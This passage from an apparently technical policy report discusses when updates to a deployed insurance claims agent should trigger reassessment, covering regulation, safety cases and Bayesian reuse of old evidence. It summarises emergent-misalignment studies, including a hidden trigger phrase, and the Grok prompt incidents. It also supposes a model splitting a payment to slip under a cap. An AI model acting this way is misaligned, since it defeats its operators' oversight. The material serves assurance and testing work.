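An effect-based trigger is hard to apply because the developer often has to test a change to find out whether it has had an effect. Samwald and colleagues partly solve this with two levels of testing. Throughout a model's life, developers run lighter evaluations, often automated, at points they choose in advance, which may be defined by time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, inference compute or access to tools. Poor results can lead to a full assessment. Compute and elapsed time therefore decide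 only when to run a lighter evaluation, and rough measures are good enough for that.

The Code leaves most of the judgement to the developer, who decides whether grounds are reasonable and whether a change is material. It also requires the developer to report, but not to get permission. An approver who borrowed Measure 7.6 would have to add a rule about who decides doubtful cases.

### Legal categories

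Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) before it enters use, and a new one after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change, unforeseen in the first assessment, that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment are exempt. If another company substantially modifies a high-risk system, it takes over the provider's duties.

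The definition covers whole systems, so it can apply to prompts, tools and filters as well as to weights. But someone still has to work out whether a new prompt changes the system's accuracy or human oversight enough to affect compliance.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of most high-risk duties. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The listed uses include risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but not paying motor and home claims, so this trigger would apply to the insurer only if its approver chose to adopt it.

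The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when its duties take effect, until their design changes significantly. Companies with such systems therefore have a reason to postpone improvements or describe them as insignificant.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and covers the most advanced AI models, uses similar wording but imposes a lighter duty. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't set a threshold for substantial modification, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is large enough to require a new report. Each developer writes its own criterion, though the public can compare it with what the developer later does.

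### Small changes with large effects

Experiments on fine-tuning are a hard test of all these triggers. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of the time it gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave none. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

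Their control experiments matter most for the choice of trigger, because they show that no compute threshold could separate the harmful fine-tune from the harmless ones. The model did not become misaligned when the researchers trained it on secure code, or when they trained it on the same insecure code but with user requests saying it was for a security class. The amount of training was practically the same in each case. The 6,000 examples are also less than a sixth of the insurer's 40,000 past claims, and the insurer's fine-tune was already thousands of times too small to trigger the one-third rule.

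Other researchers have reproduced the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI also found the effect, and largely reversed it by fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples.

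A capability trigger would miss these changes, because the models had not become more capable. Measure 7.6 covers them better, since its grounds include further training and changed tendencies. But a developer has to suspect a problem first, and researchers whom Betley and colleagues surveyed before publication found the results highly surprising. A quick test may also miss the problem. In one variant, the model gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a certain phrase, so an evaluator who didn't know the phrase would have seen almost nothing wrong.

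All these experiments used training data with something wrong in it, so they don't show that training on ordinary, well-handled claims would make an insurer's model dangerous. But if the insurer's old files included many valid claims that staff had refused on false grounds, the insurer would have reason to check for effects well beyond insurance.

Changes to prompts can cause trouble even faster. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt and admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for such changes. It promised to publish the prompts, add checks and monitor the bot around the clock. In July, Grok praised Hitler and made other antisemitic posts. xAI attributed them to an update to code upstream of the language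 model, which had been active for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions, including ones telling Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people.

Neither incident involved any training, so a trigger based on weights or training compute would not have applied. The Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025, after both incidents. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI has since signed only the Code's safety chapter. A developer must now include the system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, in the Model Report. But the chapter covers only systemic risks, and a developer has to update the report after a prompt change only if the change undermines the justification for accepting those risks, which a change that leads to a burst of offensive posts might not do.

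The May incident also shows that defining a trigger is not enough, because someone who bypasses the review process won't report the change either. The approver can require a technical control, such as software that compares a hash of the current prompt with that of the registered prompt and stops the agent if they differ. This would catch an unauthorized edit within seconds, however small. It would not stop a bad edit that the company had registered properly, so registered edits also need testing.

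Together, these cases support a two-stage trigger. Every change to the configuration gets a quick test, and a worrying result, or a change of a kind known to be risky, prompts a full review. How well this works depends on the accuracy of the quick test. Suppose 1 change in 50 is harmful, and the test catches 80% of harmful changes but wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. With 26 changes a year, the test would flag about three, most of them false alarms, and would miss a harmful change about once every ten years. If each flagged change put the agent back under human review for 30 days, the agent would spend about 90 days a year under review.

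### Reopening part of an approval

The insurer could reduce this burden if each change reopened only the parts of the approval that it affected. The approver would then need to know which evidence supports each part.

A safety case is a structured argument that links a claim about safety to evidence. Its main claim might be that the agent is safe enough to pay motor and home insurance claims without human sign-off. Several narrower claims support the main one, each backed by test results, audits or operating records. Engineers have long used safety cases for railways, nuclear plants and military equipment.

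To make the case usable after a change, the insurer records the parts of the system on which each item of evidence depends, including their versions. Call this set of parts D for a given item, and let C be the set of parts that a change affects. If D and C have no part in common, the evidence still stands. If they overlap, the insurer must renew the evidence or explain why it still holds. A claim reopens when it no longer has enough valid evidence. A simple version for the claims agent could look like this:

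| Claim | Evidence | Parts on which the evidence depends |
|---|---|---|
| No single payment exceeds $5,000 | Attempts to send larger payments through the payment system | Payment software and its settings |
| The agent cannot alter customer records | Audit of the agent's permissions | Permissions and tools |
| The filter blocks known kinds of forged invoice | Trial on 2,000 forged invoices | Filter and invoice format |
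| Serious errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000 | 40,000 payments without a serious error | Weights, prompts, tools, scaffolding, filters, inference compute and the mix of claims |

When a developer repeats the full risk assessment, the Code of Practice lets it reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", in the words of Samwald and colleagues.

The method works well for filters and permissions because their effects are easy to trace. Suppose the insurer tightens the filter that checks each invoice before the agent sees it. The error-rate evidence depends on the filter, so it overlaps with the change. But the insurer can run the new filter on the 40,000 invoices in its logs. If the filter blocks 400 of them, the other 39,600 claims would have reached the same agent in the same form, and their clean payments still count as evidence. The upper bound on the error rate rises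 only from about 1 in 13,300 to 1 in 13,200.

If the insurer loosened the filter, the old payments would still count, but the agent would now receive claims that the filter used to stop, and it has no record on those. The insurer can identify these claims from its logs and keep them under human review while the rest of the approval stands.

No such calculation is possible when the weights change, because a model uses many of the same weights for many tasks. Betley and colleagues found, for example, that training on code changed answers about unrelated subjects. Every claim about the agent's behaviour therefore depends on the weights as a whole, and any change to them reopens all those claims. Only the last row of the table lists the weights, but most of the argument for letting the agent work alone depends on that row.

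A real safety argument has the same pattern. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about catastrophic harm from misaligned models. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. This claim rests partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, partly on how the company trained the current ones, and partly on direct assessments of their alignment. Another claim is that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment.

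If Anthropic trained a successor, it would have to repeat the alignment assessment and examine the new training process. Its experience with earlier models, now including one more, would carry over, but the value of that experience would depend on how closely the successor resembled them. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Part of the claim about safeguards could still hold, because the company can keep the same monitoring software and the same restrictions on what its models can access.

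Evidence about safeguards can still depend on the model. A filter that checks invoices works the same way whichever model is used. But if the filter reads the agent's written reasons for paying, its test results depend on how the old model wrote, and a new model may justify a bad payment more convincingly. Even the payment cap can depend on the model's behavior. The system blocks any transfer above $5,000, but a new model might pay a $12,000 claim in three transfers of $4,000. If the old model never split a claim this way, nobody may have noticed that the cap applied to each payment rather than to the whole claim. The insurer should therefore list a safeguard as independent of the weights only if its test results don't rely on any assumption about how the model behaves.

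### Five changes to the claims agent

The table shows how the triggers and the dependency records apply to five common changes. It treats the claims agent as though each trigger applied to it.

| Change | More than a third of original compute | "Significantly more capable" | Grounds like those in the Code | Part of the approval to reopen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | No | No | Only if behaviour changes materially | Error rate, if a quick test finds a difference |
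| New tool | No | Rarely | Yes, if the tool materially changes what the agent can do | Permissions, and the error rate on claims where the agent uses the tool |
| Fine-tune by the insurer | Almost never | Rarely | Yes, if behaviour changes materially | Every claim about behaviour |
| Successor model from the developer | No, because the rule covers only other companies | Depends on the model | Yes | Every claim about behaviour, and any safeguard tested on the old model's output |
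| Higher payment limit | No | No | Yes, if the change in use is material | The limit on losses, and the error rate on larger claims |

After a prompt edit, the insurer should rerun a fixed set of old claims and compare the decisions, even if the edit doesn't change the prompt's meaning. If the new paragraph concerns only storm damage, the comparison should still include other claims. The insurer needs no new evidence for the cap and the permissions.

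When an agent gets a new tool, the permissions audit has to cover whatever the tool can read, change or spend. A read-only database of repair costs is much safer than a tool that edits customer records. The insurer also needs evidence of how the agent uses the tool. If the insurer finds in the logs that the agent consults the database on only 1 claim in 5, human reviewers can concentrate on those claims, provided the tool's presence doesn't change the agent's other decisions. The insurer can check this by rerunning old claims with the tool available.

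The insurer should fully review the agent's behaviour after a fine-tune, however little compute the fine-tune used. It should test the agent on claims that resemble the training data and on subjects that don't, and check the training data for habits it wouldn't want the agent to learn. The cap and the permissions still apply, so the agent doesn't have to go back to the first stage.

A successor model also reopens every behavioural claim, and the insurer knows less about what has changed than it does after its own fine-tune, when it has the training data and can compare the model before and after. For a successor, it depends on the developer's published reports and its own tests. The one-third rule does not help because, as Orrick notes, its compute threshold applies only to companies that modify another company's model. The approver therefore has to make a change of model a separate trigger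 for reopening the approval, and require the insurer to report the change before the switch.

Raising the payment limit doesn't change the model, so a trigger based only on changes to the model wouldn't reopen the approval. If the insurer raises the limit from $5,000 to $10,000, the 40,000 clean payments are no evidence of how well the agent handles claims in the new range, where fraud may be more skilful because it pays better. At 50 such claims a day, the agent would need 600 days to make the 30,000 clean payments that support an error rate below 1 in 10,000. In the meantime, the approver can leave the approval in force for claims up to $5,000 and have people review the larger ones.

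## How much of an old version's record counts for the new one

When the insurer moves the claims agent from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the approver has to reassess whether serious errors are rarer than 1 in 10,000, and decide how much 40,000 clean payments under the old version count as evidence about the new one. One method counts each old payment as a fraction of a new one. Another starts from the belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old, and calculates the highest failure rate consistent with that belief.

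### Discounting the old record

Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they want a new clinical trial to draw on data from earlier ones. A common tool is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes about an unknown quantity before seeing new data, and the likelihood is the probability of the data for each possible value of that quantity. *From priors to performance* (2026) explains that the statistician raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a, between 0 and 1, and uses the result in the prior. The old data have no effect when a is 0 and count in full when a is 1.

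If p is the serious-error rate, the likelihood of N clean payments is (1 − p)ᴺ. Raising it to the power a gives (1 − p)ᵃᴺ, which is the likelihood of aN clean payments, so N clean payments by the old version count as aN by the new one. By the rule of three, N old and n new clean payments together support a serious-error rate below about 3/(n + aN).

At a = 0.5, each old payment counts as half a new one, so the agent's 40,000 old payments count as 20,000. The target of 1 in 10,000 requires 30,000 clean payments, so Fable 5.1 needs 10,000 of its own.

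| a | Old record counts as | New clean payments needed | Days of human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30,000 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |

The result depends on the value of a. At 0.75, the agent could switch to Fable 5.1 and work alone from the first day, although the new version had never paid a claim.

Statisticians have tried to learn the weight a from the data by treating it as another unknown, but the results are awkward. *ANPP* (2024) cites a proof that, as the data grow, the learned weight goes to zero if the old and new data differ at all. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) finds that even when two very large datasets match perfectly, they barely change the starting assumption about a. If all values of a are treated as equally likely at the start, with an average of 0.5, the average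 rises to only 0.6.

*Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (2023) reviews other methods, which calculate *a* from a measure of how well the two datasets agree. These methods work poorly with clean records, because any two records without failures seem to agree. A new version with a serious-error rate of 1 in 5,000, twice the target, would still have a 14% chance of making 10,000 payments without a serious error.

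So someone has to choose *a* from outside knowledge of how similar the two versions are. Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006), in *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, report that experts don't give accurate probabilities when simply asked for a number. One cause is a stake in the answer, which the insurer's engineers would have, since each increase of 0.25 in *a* saves ten days of human review. Another is anchoring, in which an expert adjusts an earlier figure instead of starting afresh. If the approver accepted 0.5 for the last update, the discussion of the next one will probably start at 0.5, however different the change is. Bedford and colleagues recommend that the decision-maker, the experts who give the estimates, and the analyst who chooses the experts and the questions be different people.

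A fixed discount is also unsuitable because an update may introduce a fault that the old version never had. The discount treats old payments as weak tests of the new version, so enough of them can replace new tests altogether. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Fable 5.1 accepts a forgery that Fable 5 rejected. Another million clean payments under Fable 5 would not change that chance, but at a = 0.5 the formula would require no new testing once the old record reached 60,000 payments.

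### The no-worse-than claim

Engineers who replace a system usually argue that the new one is at least as good as the old one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, give two examples from regulation. A US medical device maker can get simplified approval by showing that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. French railway law requires that the system be at least as safe after any change as it was before.

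Littlewood and colleagues turn this idea into mathematics. Let p_old and p_new be the probabilities that the two systems fail on a randomly chosen task. Nobody knows either value exactly, so the no-worse-than claim takes the form of a probability:

P(p_new ≤ p_old) = c

The assessor is the person who judges the evidence, and c is their confidence that the update did not make the system worse. At c = 0.9, they think there is a 10% chance that it did.

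Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, defend this approach against the rule in IEC 61508 that only an identical system's record counts. They argue that a small change can make a system much less reliable but rarely does, and that discarding the whole record wastes relevant evidence. They describe several grounds for claiming that a new system is no worse than the old one, and most of these have a counterpart in the claims agent.

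| Ground for the claim | Example | Why c stays below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The new system is the old one plus a safety check | A second program must approve every payment | The addition may interfere with something else |
| Engineers fixed known faults | The insurer corrects a prompt that led the agent to accept one kind of forgery | Fixes sometimes create new faults |
| Developers built the new system with better methods | The developer trains a successor with a better process | A good process sometimes produces a bad system |
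| The same system will work in easier conditions | The insurer stops sending the agent storm claims | The insurer may misjudge which claims are hard |

### The worst case that the evidence allows

A claim that the new version is no worse than the old one doesn't by itself give a failure rate. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, the assessor would have to state a probability for every possible pair of values of p_old and p_new, and hardly anyone could justify those probabilities. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, considers every prior that fits them, and uses whichever gives the worst result.

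One of the examples in Littlewood and colleagues works as follows.

1. The assessor is 99% confident that the old system fails on at most 1 task in 1,000. The doubt about the old system is therefore 0.01.
2. The assessor is 90% confident that the new system is no worse, so c = 0.9.
3. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. With a probability of at least 0.89, both are right and p_new is at most 0.001.
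4. The assessor assumes the worst within these limits. If both beliefs are right, p_new is exactly 0.001. Otherwise, the new system fails every time. The expected failure probability, which is the average over the assessor's uncertainty, is 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111.
5. The new system then completes 1,000 tests without a failure. A system that always fails could not have done this, so the assessor needs a new worst case for the remaining 0.11. The worst value is now about 0.002. A much higher rate would almost certainly have caused a failure in the tests, and a lower one would do less harm.
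6. The assessor updates the probabilities. A system with a failure rate of 0.002 has a 14% chance of passing all the tests, against 37% for a rate of 0.001. The weight on the bad case falls from 11% to about 4%, and the expected failure probability falls to 0.00104.

Ten tests without a failure would reduce the expected failure probability from 0.111 to 0.005. But after 10,000 such tests it is still 0.001, and further tests cannot lower it. This is because the assessor has said only that the old system's failure probability is probably no higher than 0.001 and that the new system is probably no worse than the old one. In the worst case consistent with those statements, both systems have a failure probability of exactly 0.001.

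The same calculation applies to the claims agent. The old record supports an error rate below about 1 in 13,000 at 95% confidence. If the assessor had no view about the rate beforehand, there is a roughly 95% probability that the true rate is below that bound, so the doubt about the old version is 0.05. The table shows how many clean payments Fable 5.1 would need before its expected serious-error probability fell to 1 in 10,000.

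| Confidence that Fable 5.1 is no worse | New clean payments needed |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 900 |
| 0.9 | 2,400 |
| 0.8 | 4,400 |
| 0.5 | 13,000 |
| Old record ignored, all error rates equally likely at first | 10,000 |

These numbers are lower than those for discounting partly because an expected value of 1 in 10,000 is easier to meet than a 95% bound at the same level. In the table, using the old record removes most of the testing needed at c = 0.9 but increases it at c = 0.5. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a cautious value for a bug fix, because programmers succeed more often than they do harm, but in this example that value would make the old record useless.

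This calculation also limits how low the expected error probability can go. If the insurer later wanted 1 in 100,000, the calculation could never support it, even after Fable 5.1 had made a million payments without an error, even though that record alone would support a bound of about 1 in 330,000. An assessor who gets this absurd result has left out something relevant, usually the chance that the old system was much better than its stated bound.

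### Certainty and perfection

Suppose the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, so that c = 1. Littlewood and colleagues prove that using all the assessor's beliefs about the old version's failure rate as the prior for the new one is too optimistic once the new version has passed some tests, even though it seems cautious.

Suppose, for example, that an assessor thinks the old agent's serious-error rate is either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 100, and considers the two equally likely. If the assessor believes the same about the new agent, 10,000 payments without a serious error rule out the higher rate, and the expected rate falls to 1 in 100,000.

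But the update might have improved a very bad agent to a rate of 1 in 5,000 and left a very good one unchanged. The new agent would still never be worse than the old one, but the bad agent's fault, once obvious, would be harder to find in tests. An agent with a rate of 1 in 5,000 has a 14% chance of making 10,000 clean payments, so the assessor can't rule it out. The expected rate is then about 1 in 29,000.

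The error grows with the amount of testing. In one example, Littlewood and colleagues model the old system's failure probability with a beta distribution, a standard curve for unknown probabilities, with a mean of about 0.001. With c = 1 and 100,000 tests without a failure, the worst-case expected failure probability is 26 in a million. Using the old system's distribution as the prior gives about 9 in a million, roughly a third of the worst-case figure.

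Believing that the old system may be perfect has the opposite effect and removes the lower limit. In the earlier example with c = 0.9, suppose the assessor thinks the old system has a 50% chance of never failing. The new system then has at least a 40% chance of never failing. A perfect system passes every test, so each clean test makes it more likely that the system is perfect. The expected failure probability falls to 0.00036 after 1,000 clean tests and to 0.000037 after 10,000, and it keeps falling towards zero.

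Salako and colleagues apply this idea to software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Such software can be simple enough to contain no faults. That belief isn't credible for the claims agent, because someone will eventually submit a forgery good enough to fool it. The assessor can instead describe in more detail how good the old version might be. For an old system with an average failure probability of 0.001 and c = 0.9, Littlewood and colleagues find that a full description reduces the lower limit from 0.001 to about 0.0001, without any belief in perfection.

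### When a longer record stops helping

Approvers often want a confidence bound instead of an expected value, and this changes the worst-case prior, which depends on the question being asked. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that using the worst-case prior for one question to answer another will give overly optimistic results. Salako and Muhammad (2025) work out the worst case for the chance that software will keep running without a failure in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

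Zhao and colleagues calculate confidence bounds for self-driving cars. In their example, a company wants to show with 95% confidence that its car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than US drivers did in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Before any road tests, the company is 90% confident that the car's rate is a hundred times lower. Given that confidence, the car needs to drive 69 million miles without a fatal accident. After it has done so, the company updates the software.

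| Confidence that the update is no worse | Further miles without a fatal accident |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 19 million |
| 0.8 | 170 million |

The old version's record therefore carries over in full only if the company is certain that the new version is no worse. At 99% confidence, the update needs more than a quarter of the original test miles, and at 80% it needs about two and a half times as many miles as the original version did. Part of the reason is that the company's initial 90% confidence applied only to the old version. For the new one, the company states only a weaker belief, that it is probably no worse.

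Beyond a certain point, the new version needs more miles as the old version's clean record grows. This happens because the worst-case prior includes a small chance that the old version is almost perfect while the new one just misses the target, and each clean mile the old version drives makes this combination more likely.

Salako and colleagues found the same effect with every form of the no-worse-than claim they tried. They also found that an assessor who counts a short record from the old version could need more tests than one who starts fresh. They expect readers to reject the idea that an excellent old version makes an inadequate successor likely, but the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule it out. An assessor could avoid these problems by switching to whichever set of assumptions gives the best result, but Salako and colleagues call that unethical and dangerous. The assessor has to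 choose assumptions based on the evidence.

A stronger claim removes the problem where the evidence supports it. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) defines "unconditional improvement" as the belief that the new version is no worse than the old one with probability c, however good the old one is. An ordinary no-worse-than claim with c = 0.9 could be false in the cases where the old version is excellent, but under an unconditional claim the probability is still 0.9 in those cases. More failure-free work by the old version therefore never reduces confidence in the new one. If the old record is very long, confidence that the new version meets its target rises to c before the new version has completed a single task.

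The new version's own record has to supply the rest. Suppose c = 0.9 and the approver requires 95% confidence that the claims agent's serious-error rate is below 1 in 10,000. The odds must then rise from 9:1 to 19:1. If the insurer had aimed for a rate of 1 in 100,000, each clean payment would multiply the odds by about 1.00009, and the new version would need about 8,300 clean payments. That number is a minimum because the formula assumes an unlimited old record, but it is far below 30,000.

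Adding a safety check is the clearest case of unconditional improvement. If the new agent is the old one plus a second program that can only block payments, the old agent would also have made every payment that the new one makes. The new agent's bad payments are therefore a subset of the old agent's, whatever the old error rate was. This argument doesn't apply to a new model that the insurer adopts because it is faster or cheaper. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and her co-authors likewise point out that a change that improves a car's performance need not improve its safety.

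*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) calculates how much new testing an old record can replace. In its numerical example, a self-driving car has driven in one city through the winter and is about to drive there in summer. Bad conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car will be no less safe in summer. The target is a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

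After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence that the target is met is 84.4% with no winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. The winter record replaces about 120 summer scenarios, so each old scenario counts as about 0.12 of a new one. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows, so a fixed discount would not be accurate for records of every size.

An approver can't apply 0.12 directly to a new model, because the example changed only the environment and the paper leaves software updates to future work. Still, the example suggests that a = 0.5 may be too high. At 0.12, the agent's 40,000 old payments would count as 4,800, and Fable 5.1 would need another 25,200.

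### Whether an opaque model can support the claim

All these calculations need a value for c, which is hard to justify when the changed part is a trained model. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) contrast machine learning with established safety practice, in which engineers change a critical system as little as possible and document every change. Developers retrain learned systems often, and retraining leaves no description of the changes for an assessor to check.

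Their experiment also shows that a new version of a model can be no worse than the old one even though the system containing it is worse. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions at successive stages. A separate safety monitor, which involved no machine learning, detected obstacles with a laser sensor and applied the brakes. Each version drove through 2,400 scenarios, with and without the monitor. The largest reversal of this kind came with twice the usual number of vehicles on the road.

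| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

Further training reduced the network's own crashes by 26% but increased the complete car's crashes by 18%. The network had learned to avoid many of the dangers that the monitor handled well, and more of the remaining dangers were ones that the monitor handled badly. These simulated cars crashed far more often than any real product would, so the experiment shows that such reversals can happen, not that they are common.

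The claims agent could have the same problem with its fraud filter. Fable 5.1 might accept fewer forgeries than Fable 5 and still let more bad payments through, if the forgeries it accepts are the ones the filter misses. The insurer also can't estimate the rate of bad payments by multiplying the new model's error rate by the filter's old miss rate. In the experiment, the equivalent calculation underestimated the car's accident rate by 39%, averaged over all traffic conditions. The no-worse-than claim therefore has to cover the full configuration.

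One reply to the opacity objection is that testing can replace an explanation of the change. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) answer common doubts about changed components in their template safety arguments for autonomous systems that use machine learning. If engineers can't trace a change to the system's requirements, they can repeat earlier tests to check that performance hasn't fallen. If a change is too complex to specify, they can test more and release the new version on a small scale first. If changes come too often to assess one by one, the team suggests a monitor that continually checks performance. Monitoring helps to detect trouble, but given the experiment with the simulated car, an assessor can't assume that a safety monitor works equally well with every version.

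Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on parts of the system that don't learn. A self-driving car, for example, may have a simple program that brings it safely to a stop, and engineers can verify that program by conventional methods. The comparable part of the claims agent is the payment cap, which limits the size of a loss but provides no evidence about the error rate.

The assessor could also estimate c from how often similar updates have made a system worse. Salako and colleagues recommend historical evidence of this kind, which doesn't require anyone to understand the model, but it accumulates slowly. If the insurer had adopted 20 new models and none had raised the serious-error rate, it could be 95% confident that the chance of a harmful update was below 14%, which supports a c of about 0.86. At one release every 12 weeks, 20 updates take more than four and a half years.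 The insurer would also need tens of thousands of payments under each model to know whether the serious-error rate had risen. Insurers that use the same models could pool their results if their agents were similar enough.

In 2020, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no one who had assigned a value to c in practice, and they chose the values in their own examples arbitrarily. The calculations are therefore most useful for checking an argument. If an insurer proposes to switch models after only 900 clean payments, the approver can calculate that this requires 99% confidence that the new model is no worse, and ask for evidence to support it.

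A sound value of c can still mislead if the mix of tasks changes. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticises methods, including conservative Bayesian inference, that use a single failure rate for all driving conditions. In his constructed examples, these methods can be too optimistic, and he proposes a separate failure rate for each condition.

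The same thing could happen with insurance. Suppose Fable 5 makes serious errors on 1 in 20,000 claims, whatever the kind. Fable 5.1 makes them on 1 in 40,000 ordinary claims but on 1 in 2,000 storm claims. If storm claims are 5% of the total, Fable 5.1 has a slightly lower error rate overall, so the no-worse-than claim is true. In a month when half the claims come from storms, its error rate rises to about 1 in 3,800, while Fable 5's would have stayed at 1 in 20,000. To guard against this, the approver can require a separate no-worse-than claim for each important kind of work, but each kind then has a shorter record. If 2,000 of the 40,000 old payments were for storm damage, they can show only that the error rate on storm claims was below about 1 in 670.

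How much the old record counts therefore depends on the reasons for the update. If the insurer adds a program that can only block payments, it can defend a high c on the day of the change and keep most of the credit. If it replaces Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, it will have to get its main evidence for c by testing both versions on the same claims. Until it does, the approver has little basis for counting any of the 40,000 payments.

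## Testing a new version against the approved one

To help show that Fable 5.1 is no worse than Fable 5, the insurer can run both on the same claims and compare their decisions. It can summarise the comparison using several measures, and the two versions can look equivalent by one measure but very different by another.

### What the usual comparisons miss

Developers usually introduce a new model with its average benchmark scores, which don't measure how reliable it is in use. Zhao likens difficult benchmarks to fault-finding tests, which favour hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance tests instead sample ordinary use to estimate how often a system will fail. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times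 as many failures as removing 100 of these rare faults.

A regression test is a fixed set of cases that a team reruns after each change to check that nothing has broken. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically running a fixed set of core tasks and past failures whenever the model version or prompt templates change. Because two good answers can differ in wording, the team looks for new factual errors or weakened refusals instead of requiring identical text. *Chronicle* (2026) describes software that builds regression tests from recorded incidents, such as a wrong refund. The software replays the recorded steps and runs new code only where the team wants to test it, since rerunning the whole agent rarely reproduces the failure.

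The insurer can use such a test to confirm that Fable 5.1 still rejects the forgeries staff have already caught. It can't estimate a failure rate from the result, because it deliberately chose troublesome cases.

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied flips between successive releases of open models. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor, Qwen3, chose the howler monkey. On one set of programming problems, the old versions solved 121 to 296, depending on the model, and the new versions failed on 17 to 40 of those. Sheng and Lu also looked for signals that predict which answers will flip, but none was best for every task and update. The signals require access to a model's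 internals, which an insurer that rents its model doesn't have. Flips can also occur when another component changes, and *RAGFlip* (2026) measures them after a change of retriever, the part of a system that finds documents for the model.

Research on this problem predates today's chatbots. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) credits Bansal and colleagues in 2019 and Srivastava and colleagues in 2020 with pointing out that an update can break behaviour users rely on even when average accuracy improves. In 2021, Yan and colleagues trained image classifiers to produce fewer negative flips, and Xie and colleagues applied the same measure to language models. In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues trained an adapter, a small add-on to a model, to make a new language model more compatible with the one it replaced.

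The simplest measure is overall disagreement, the share of cases in which the two versions decide differently. Nobody has to know the right answer to compute it, but it counts improvements and harmless changes along with new errors. Suppose both versions of the claims agent decide the same 1,000 claims:

| Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 860 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 |
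| Wrong | Right | 40 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different decision | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong, with the same decision | 40 |

Each version is right on 900 claims, so accuracy is unchanged at 90%. But the versions disagree on 100 claims (10%), and 40 customers whose claims Fable 5 handled correctly would now get a wrong decision. None of these measures reflects how serious the errors are. The 40 new errors could be small underpayments or large payments on forged invoices.

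### Run-to-run variation

The same version can also decide the same claim differently on two runs. Developers can switch off the deliberate randomness in a model's word choice by setting its "temperature" to zero, but some variation remains. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces it to servers processing requests in batches. The make-up of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round, a different order gives a slightly different sum. If two candidate words have almost equal scores, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the words that follow may change too.

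Results tend to vary more between runs when the outputs are longer. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that rerunning the same set-up changed the result on at most 1.5% of classification items but on more than 9% of maths problems, which need longer answers.

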